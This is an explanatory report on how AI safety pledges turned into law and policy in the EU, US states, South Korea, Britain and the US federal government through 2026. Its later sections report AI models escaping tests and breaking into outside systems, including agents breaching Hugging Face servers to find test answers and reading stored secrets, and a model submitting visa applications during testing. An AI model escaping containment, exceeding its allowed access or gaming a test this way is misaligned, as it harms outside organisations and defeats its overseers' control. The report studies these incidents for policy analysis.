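However, the Code calls for more internal controls than most companies had offered. The arrangement it treats as sufficient includes internal audit and a senior executive in charge of monitoring risk, who can't also run research or product development. Companies must also check at least once a year whether they have followed their own framework, and record any failures and the reasons for them.

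The Code is also much more specific about outside evaluators than the White House promises were. A signatory must involve independent evaluators unless it can show that one of two exceptions applied. After release, it must give an "adequate number" of them free access to the model's most capable version, to that version's written reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. This access isn't required for models that are no riskier than one already judged safe. The company can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their publications by more than 30 business days.

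The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. It must later explain the root cause. Each period starts only when the company learns that its model was involved, so a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report.

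The public will see less under the Code than under the Seoul commitments. A company must give the AI Office its unredacted framework but has to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. This is reasonable if officials read the documents critically, since a company can tell a regulator details that would help an attacker if published. However, researchers who score the frameworks, such as those at SaferAI, will have less information to use.

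### Who signed the Code

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 28 companies that signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in other ways that it meets the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. No Chinese developer is on the list.

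The number of signatures overstates the Code's reach. Many of the 28 signatories are small firms, and the safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the chapter's drafting assumed it would cover between five and fifteen companies. They warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them far from the frontier, and asked the Commission to update the threshold.

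Mistral, which missed the Seoul deadline, is the clearest case of a company that the law reached and the summits did not.

Developers have also written documents with the new laws in mind. In July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI set out how its safety, security and transparency work fitted the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Anthropic's separate compliance framework takes its definition of catastrophe from American state law. These documents show that legal duties changed what the companies wrote. They are weaker evidence that the duties changed testing, because a company can describe its existing practices in a regulator's terms.

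### What the Commission has done with its powers

The AI Office could only engage with developers informally until 2 August 2026, when it gained the power to compel them, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself, restrict or recall a model in the EU, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover. A company can also be fined just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation, notes Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, quoted by The Next Web.

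The prospect of these powers may have changed Anthropic's behaviour before they took effect. The Commission had spent months asking the company for access to its Mythos model. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, a spokesperson said the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it once the powers started. In June, Anthropic agreed to give the Commission access. By then OpenAI had offered the Commission access to one of its own models, which also put pressure on Anthropic.

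The Commission sent its first formal requests for information by early September. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) links to a report that more than 30 providers received requests. The requests covered security, independent testing and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission thus used its new powers early to ask about independent testing, which the other laws mostly do not address.

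The Commission then asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their models' break-ins during tests that summer, including whether these had affected any organisation in the EU. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged these insufficient. The Commission no longer had to accept incomplete answers from companies that chose what to disclose.

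On 9 October the Commission also called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, to discuss models escaping control. The Commission lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as the panel's chair. In 2023 he led the Leverhulme review, which could grade only what companies chose to publish before the Bletchley summit. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk.

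*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of the two companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January. After four months, the only enforcement steps the Commission has confirmed against them are sending information requests and assessing the replies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, quoted by Soares, calls such requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

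The Commission also has practical reasons to move slowly. The Next Web reports that the unit responsible for using the new powers had 36 staff when those powers took effect, whereas the chairs who drafted the safety chapter had recommended 100. Large fines would also fall mainly on American companies. President Trump threatened the EU with tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, and he could do so again.

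### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, and the breaches happened during tests. The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the exemption covers those tests.

The Commission told Soares that a developer's duties run from the start of a model's large training run until its retirement. The Code supports this view, since its signatories accept that they should manage risks during development, including before a model reaches the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

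Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less sure. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market. An unreleased model that breaks into a real company's systems doesn't fit that design well. Another difficulty, according to Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin, is that a company threatened with a recall can say it has already shut the model down and moved to another. He suggests that regulators could require preventive measures, such as cutting off internet access until a developer has fixed the problem.

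The reporting duty has a similar gap. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* (2026) notes that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report about an incident in May 2026 in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. The spokesperson added that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

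In another case, OpenAI did file a serious-incident report, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required it. Herbosch, who advises the Commission as a member of its Scientific Panel, thinks that OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be (*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, 2026). The law has at least prompted some reporting, but officials may first learn of an incident from the press if the developer decides that it falls below the law's undefined reporting threshold.

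### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. It places its heaviest duties on those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

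Stelling and colleagues note that the framework required by the Californian law must also cover models a company uses only internally. Companies therefore can't wait until release day to start managing risk. In Europe, lawyers are disputing whether the same is true.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same computing and revenue thresholds. Large developers must register with the state and publish a framework, and every covered developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The state opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports.

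New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is shorter than most of the Code's deadlines, but the act covers a much narrower set of events. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and so does the theft of model weights. The act defines catastrophic risk as involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If an AI agent broke into a company's network and hurt nobody, the break-in would not qualify under any of these headings. Under the European Code, it could count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days.

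New York has also exempted the incident reports from its public records law, so officials may learn of a near-disaster while customers, researchers and rival developers whose systems have the same flaw do not. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to be frank, and New York could still inform others by publishing summaries without names. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) observed at the end of November that companies still decided what to report, when and how after their AI systems got out of control.

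The state fines are small for frontier AI developers. California can charge up to $1 million per violation. New York can charge up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). The EU, by contrast, could fine a developer with $10 billion in yearly sales up to $300 million. The state laws therefore depend less on the money than on the embarrassment of being fined for breaking a published framework and the attention of investors and courts.

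Illinois has passed its own law, which takes effect in 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than lawmakers can update detailed rules.

Federal action is the main threat to these laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them with a federal law. But an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and New York was still hiring enforcement staff and registering companies in November 2026.

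### South Korea

South Korea, which co-hosted the second summit, put its AI Basic Act into force in January 2026. Developers of models above a computing threshold must identify and reduce risks, set up a system for handling incidents, and report to the science ministry. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year. For a large developer, the duty to report to the ministry probably matters more than the fine. Severe risks are a small part of the act, which is mostly about promoting the industry and labelling AI-made content.

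### Why Britain has no equivalent law

Britain started the summits and built the best-known testing institute, but it has no law aimed at frontier developers. Sunak's government wanted to understand the models before regulating them. Labour had promised binding rules. After it won the 2024 election, the new government said it would seek to legislate for the most powerful models, but it has not done so.

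Sunak's argument has weakened, since AISI has now been testing models for three years. Two other considerations probably explain more of the delay. AISI depends on American companies to give it models before release, and a law they disliked could make them less willing to do so. British governments have also wanted to stay close to Washington, which has opposed foreign AI rules since early 2025. Britain is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer could more easily delay launching a product in Britain.

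In October 2026, the UK government moved some way towards legal duties when Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. He said they would include "identifying and reporting on serious incidents and near misses" (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). AISI and Britain's cybersecurity agency would also help develop ways to contain agents that escape control. Narayan confirmed that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

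The addition of near misses is significant because they can reveal a weakness before it hurts anyone, whereas the Californian and New York laws mainly cover incidents that have already harmed someone. But the British government had not yet decided which organisations would have to report, or what would count as an incident. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks told Muncaster that the scheme's success would depend on those definitions. She added that a reporting duty achieves little if companies take months to notice what their agents have done, and wanted companies to monitor agents as they run.

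The amendments would introduce a version of incident reporting in Britain, but would not require developers to publish a safety framework or let AISI test their models. Burnham did not propose a domestic law on frontier models in his response to the AISI directors' letter in November.

### A trial run, or the companies' own rules?

The dates partly support the idea that the pledges were a trial run, in which governments watched companies attempt a practice before making it compulsory. The Code and SB 53 followed within about seven months of the Seoul deadline for frameworks. By then lawmakers could see that a framework was feasible, and companies that already had one could hardly argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

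The pledges made at the Seoul summit did not produce the AI Act itself, which the European Parliament had passed two months earlier. If voluntary practices serve as a trial for legislation, the resulting laws should also correct their weaknesses, but none has fully removed each company's freedom to set its own limit on acceptable risk.

The other interpretation is that companies wrote the standards and the law then codified them. This fits California best. A large developer there writes its own framework and faces a fine for breaking it, so a company that promises to pause takes a legal risk that a company that "may consider" pausing avoids. Future frameworks could become vaguer as a result. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have required yearly outside audits. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires companies only to disclose what outside evaluation they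 used. In New York, negotiations with the governor similarly cut the fines the legislature had passed to a tenth of their original size.

Although SB 53 lets companies write their own rules, it makes those rules legally binding. Before 2026, a developer that ignored its framework risked only bad publicity. The law also requires new companies with enough money and computing power to write a framework, whether or not they ever attended a summit.

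The EU's Code takes its tiers and its rule on halting from the companies' frameworks, but its audit arrangements, evaluators' rights and reporting deadlines mostly come from elsewhere. It also requires each framework to be at least "state-of-the-art". If one developer finds a better way to manage a risk, officials can expect the others to catch up, which would gradually raise the standard. The requirement could also reduce safety if the leading companies all relax their practices together, because those practices largely define the state of the art.

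The EU is also the only one of these governments that could plausibly restrict or recall a model because it disagrees with the company about how much risk to accept. It has not done so yet. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, so in an investigation the Commission would have to decide whether the companies' own risk assessments were good enough.

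## What has American policy asked of developers since 2025?

Since January 2025 the federal government has made many requests of AI developers but imposed few requirements. President Trump ended the rule requiring the largest developers to report their safety tests. His administration has since invited developers to submit powerful models for review before release, told them to report models that misbehave, and got six companies to promise to hire outside auditors. It has kept the American testing centre open, but the centre lost two directors in 2026, and officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reviews of models.

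### What ended and what survived

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Developers no longer had to tell officials that they were training a very large model, how they protected its weights, or what their red-team tests had found. Linklaters, a law firm, saw the decision as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation.

It is hard to say how much revoking the order reduced safety. The order had never allowed officials to stop a release, so revoking it reduced the information the government received more than it loosened limits on developers.

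The companies' 2023 promises to the White House remained in place, since they had never depended on the order. The US AI Safety Institute also remained, as did the testing agreements it had signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute later renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk.

### One testing centre, three names

In June 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), four months after Britain dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name. The US Department of Commerce kept CAISI inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) but also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That task is in tension with testing models, because a published finding that an American model is dangerous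 could give foreign regulators a reason to act.

In May 2026 the centre nevertheless signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Including OpenAI and Anthropic, it then had agreements with five developers, up from two under President Biden.

Its leadership was much less stable. In April 2026 the administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, four days after he became director. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary that many people attributed the removal to the administration's hostility towards Burns's former employer. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

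The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This suggests that OpenAI finds it useful, though a stronger federal tester could also help companies argue that state laws are unnecessary.

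On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". By mid-October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### An invitation to submit models

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on AI. The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over worries about American competitiveness. The final version cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

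*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. The public would get the model later.

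Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to trusted defenders. The government was asking companies to do what one of them had recently done, as Britain had with much of its 2023 list of good practice.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers take part? | Yes | No |
| Which models? | Those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with a lower threshold for biological models | Those that pass a threshold in classified cyber tests |
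| What does the government get? | Reports on training, red-team tests and security | The model itself, for up to 30 days |
| Can the government block a release? | No | No |

Biden's order compelled developers to report, but Trump's rules out any mandatory licence or permit, so PPC Land, a marketing news site, exaggerates when it says the new order brings American policy full circle. Letting officials test models themselves is an improvement, because they may find flaws that the developer missed, whereas a report contains only what the developer found. A threshold based on ability is also more sensible than one based on computing power, which is a rough guide to danger. The main loss is in scope, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

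The scheme is voluntary, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Skadden, warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that decline to join may find it harder to win government contracts or to become trusted partners for other developers' models. They see the scheme as a continuation of the 2023 commitments with a narrower focus on national security.

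The agencies had until 1 August to design the scheme. On 4 August, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and some smaller companies were in Washington to review a draft. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish it. Keeping the cyber tests secret makes sense, because attackers could learn from them and developers could train their models to pass. Those reasons don't apply to the basic terms, such as what a company agrees to do when officials find a serious flaw. While the terms stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company that joined has kept to them.

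### The halt to public reports

Later in June, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies put the new order into effect. Gizmodo's summary of the story, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, describes a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

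Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about the reported halt (Budd, 2026). He argued in a statement that the centre's research helps American companies that build models and the tests for them (Senator Budd's office, 2026). In August Khanna asked why the centre had also stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

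The halt was not complete. In July the centre and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, and the centre later published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities, though both models are Chinese. The centre also helped write October's guidance on handling incidents during training, but that guidance does not assess any model.

The lack of published test reports therefore matters most for American models. In 2024 the two institutes' reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were the best public evidence that governments were testing models before release. The centre can still tell a developer privately that its safeguards failed, but the company's customers won't know, and the company will be under less pressure to fix the problem quickly.

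### Who the centre answers to

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). The three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

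The Associated Press reported on 8 November that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre.

Critics told the Associated Press they feared that political appointees could change or suppress findings to please the industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the work. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs.

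There is no public example of the White House changing a test result, but such a change would be hard to detect now that the centre publishes so little about American models. The informal arrangement makes detection harder still, because there is no public rule on who may see or edit a finding. Kratsios also has a conflict of interest, because he has been urging other countries to build on American AI and a bad test result would make that harder.

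### The dispute over British access

The administration's preference for reviewing models first soon affected Britain. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the American government blocked Anthropic earlier in 2026 from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. In September Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.1, said that only a set of American organisations could use it, and did not give it to AISI for testing. The company said it was working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad.

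On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross runs, had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. The official added that the developers were American and that the White House had applied the same policy to each new frontier model.

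Anthropic seems to have complied. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had kept from AISI within a month. OpenAI's response is less clear because it declined to comment. It had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release earlier the same month.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision and that developers could again give AISI early access. Reuters' account of the story, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), presents the change as a softer American position on international safety work. Britain's AI minister later confirmed that AISI was testing frontier models again.

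The White House's reason had some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American government systems is dangerous to share before someone has fixed them, and each extra recipient adds some risk of a leak. But AISI is a government institute in an allied country, it had tested such models for years, and in 2024 the two countries' institutes had agreed to share access as well as findings. The policy left AISI with less access than METR, a private American non-profit that published an evaluation of Opus 5.5 on launch day with Anthropic's cooperation.

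Before September, the obvious weakness of voluntary testing was that a developer could refuse. The dispute showed that the developer's government can also end the testing, without passing a law or even issuing an order. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the US government for far more than on the British government, so a request was apparently enough for at least one of them, and AISI could only wait.

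The interruption was short, with 17 days between the two press reports. But access resumed nearly three weeks after the 22 September launches, too late for AISI to find flaws in those models before customers could use them.

A British law could have required testing before a company sold a model in Britain, but it would have given the government little power over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to Americans. The European Commission has the power to demand access, but a company might one day have to choose between a European demand and an American request.

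### The White House Accord

Trump hosted the leading developers at the White House on 29 September, after several of their models had broken into outside systems during tests that summer. Six companies signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (owned by SpaceX). All except xAI had also signed the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, both among the first signatories in 2023, did not sign the accord.

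The accord is about a page long and describes four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Each company is to begin with internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical risks and ensure that models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways.

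An internal team then checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company addresses their findings.

Banks use much the same structure so that no one has to rely on the word of the people who took the risk. A separate department checks that traders stay within their limits, outside auditors check that department, and directors are accountable for the whole arrangement.

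The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The accord says that laws or regulations might eventually make sense, but it creates no legal duty.

### The task force and its deadlines

Days after the signing, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on its start in mid-October.

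The task force had already told developers on 9 October to report any rogue behaviour by their models and correct it immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that, according to a State Department spokesman, the directive was a response to a case in which an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing. Gold describes the directive as a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

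The directive used stricter language than the accord, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It is unclear what the task force could do to a company that ignored it. But developers want government contracts and permission to share their models abroad, so they have reasons to comply even without a fine.

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the six companies and the White House announced one. Stan (2026) lists the deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

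| What each company is to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
| Choose an outside auditor and sign it up | December 2026 |
| Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to check that it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

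The last item is only an aim, according to the statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. The order of the deadlines is a little odd, since companies are to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for an auditor to check. An auditor could use that month to help make the standards testable, but it would then be judging rules it had helped to write.

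### How the accord compares with the 2023 commitments

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Weapons, cyberattacks, use of tools, self-replication, bias | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; models entering systems in unintended ways |
| When to look for them | Before each major release | During training and deployment |
| Outside check | Independent experts test the model | An independent auditor assesses the company's controls |
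| Inside check | Internal red-teaming | An internal team and an independent board committee |
| If someone finds a problem | No promise | Fix it |
| Publication | Report safety tests and limitations for each significant release | No promise to publish audits or tests |
| Security of model weights | Limit access and detect insider threats | No separate promise |
| Work with other companies | Join a forum for shared standards | Meet regularly to set standards |
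| Deadlines | None | Five, agreed two months after signing |

Neither text is clearly more specific overall. The 2023 commitments gave more detail on what to test for. The accord leaves each company to write its own controls and even its own "minimum" standards, but it is much clearer about who has to check them. It also includes a promise to fix problems, which the 2023 text lacked, though a company could avoid much of that promise by deciding that a finding is not a problem.

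The accord requires less disclosure than the 2023 commitments did. Those commitments obliged companies to publish their red-teaming procedures and safety evaluations, which allowed Wang and colleagues to score sixteen companies against them. Nobody could score companies against the accord in the same way. An outsider may learn that an auditor exists and that a committee met, but the accord doesn't oblige a company to reveal what either of them concluded.

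The accord could add most through outside checks. Outside red-teamers test a model, often briefly, and report its flaws. An auditor with proper access could find out whether managers acted on those flaws, and whether they rushed the tests to meet a launch date, as a whistleblower alleged about GPT-4o. The auditor could also examine models that a company uses only internally. Most safety frameworks scored poorly on internal audit in 2025, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

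The accord may not be the only reason for any improvement. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which already calls for internal audit and outside evaluators. Meta refused to sign it, so a new audit system at Meta would be better evidence that the accord had an effect.

### For and against self-policing

The administration argues that it gets better results by working with companies than by regulating them, as the vice president said at the launch (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and compared the accord to a constitution. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

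This view has some merit. Congress could easily have spent a year on a bill that six competing companies would have lobbied to weaken, and the models it described might have been obsolete by the time it passed. Within weeks of their worst incidents, the companies instead promised a full audit structure. Because they promised it together, none of them has to fear bearing the cost alone. Informal contact can also help when a discovery is too sensitive for public debate. At the December meeting, officials and companies discussed weaknesses that AI had recently found in cryptography, and repeated the government's view that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

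The strongest reply is that the accord has no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding", which means a company that breaks it faces only embarrassment. A law can impose penalties as well as embarrassment.

Nobody has clear responsibility for enforcing the accord. In November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. Under the December timetable, a committee of each company's own board reviews compliance. Directors owe their duty to the company, and most of the people at greatest risk from a dangerous model are not its shareholders. Independent directors can still be tough, and those at listed companies answer to shareholders.

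The companies also choose their own auditors, just as companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. But financial auditors work to common standards, publish an opinion, and can lose their licence or be sued if they are careless. AI auditors don't belong to an equivalent profession. Their field is small, and an evaluator that is too critical may lose one of its few possible clients. Publishing the audits would help, because other experts could then see whether an auditor had asked hard questions.

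Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start". That seems about right, because the companies have promised to build a system that could catch serious failures but have kept almost complete control over how strict it is and what the public learns from it. By January 2027 it should be possible to see whether each company has hired an auditor, which is one small part of the accord.

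### Senator Warner's alternative

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would give the government access to new models 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it. Trump's June order provides for up to 30 days of access before a model goes to trusted partners, rather than before it goes to the general public, so the period is closer to Warner's 45 days than it appears.

The extra time would be useful, since AISI found that models can do more when testers let them work for longer. But six weeks is a long wait for developers, because a rival may release a better model in the meantime. A legal right of access would matter more than the number of days. Under the June order, a developer in a hurry can choose not to take part, and the public might never find out because the scheme's terms are secret.

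## Have the practices held under competition and in the 2026 incidents?

The practices have held only in part. Developers have published some system cards late and skipped others, and several have loosened their promises to stop work on a dangerous model. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta broke into outside systems during tests, a risk the safety frameworks barely addressed. But OpenAI then paused training and shelved a model it had planned to release, though no pledge or law clearly required either step.

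### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a system card until about three weeks later. The first version of the card was six pages long and contained little about severe risks. Google explained that the release was "experimental" and that a full report would follow when the model became generally available. But anyone with a free account could use the model within days of its launch.

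That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them. The parliamentarians had the stronger argument about the purpose of the commitments, since a system card is most useful in the first weeks after a model's release, when outsiders know least about it. But neither the Seoul text nor the White House promises set a deadline for publishing one, so Google could delay without clearly breaking its commitments.

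Other developers had similar lapses that year. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This was at least arguable, because OpenAI already had stronger models. xAI launched Grok 4 in July and published a card about six weeks later. That delay was harder to justify, because xAI had called the model the smartest AI in the world at launch.

California has required such reports since January 2026. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model. OpenAI usually published on time before the law, so this is weak evidence of the law's effect. A better test would be whether companies that used to publish late, such as xAI, now publish on time.

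### Looser promises to stop

In February 2025, just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) repeated a rule from its first framework: only models that scored "high" or below after safeguards could "continue to be developed". Two months later, the company revised the framework to let work on a model at the Critical level continue if safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". Both versions depend on OpenAI's judgement, but an outsider could have told more easily whether the company had broken the old one.

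In the same revision, OpenAI added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to make any such change public and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Google DeepMind had added a similar condition that February. It wrote that adopting its framework's measures "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The company reasoned that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers had them too.

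Anthropic made the biggest change. In February 2026 it withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic argued that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without them, the world could end up less safe.

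All three companies made much the same argument, and it has some force. A careful developer that stops for a year may let a careless one take the lead. But the argument has the same weakness as DeepSeek's policy, because the least careful company ends up setting the standard. The companies themselves added the exception for what competitors do, which is not in the Seoul commitments.

Some revisions were stricter. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks and extended some of its safety reviews to large internal deployments. Meta added loss of control to its own list of risks in April 2026. Adding a risk to a list is easier than promising to stop, though, because a company can study a new risk without delaying a product.

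### OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with their usual safeguards removed. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets.

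OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered this risk only partly. It tracked hacking ability, and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had reached the High level. But the framework required safeguards to reduce severe risks during development only at the higher Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run and test that involved tools.

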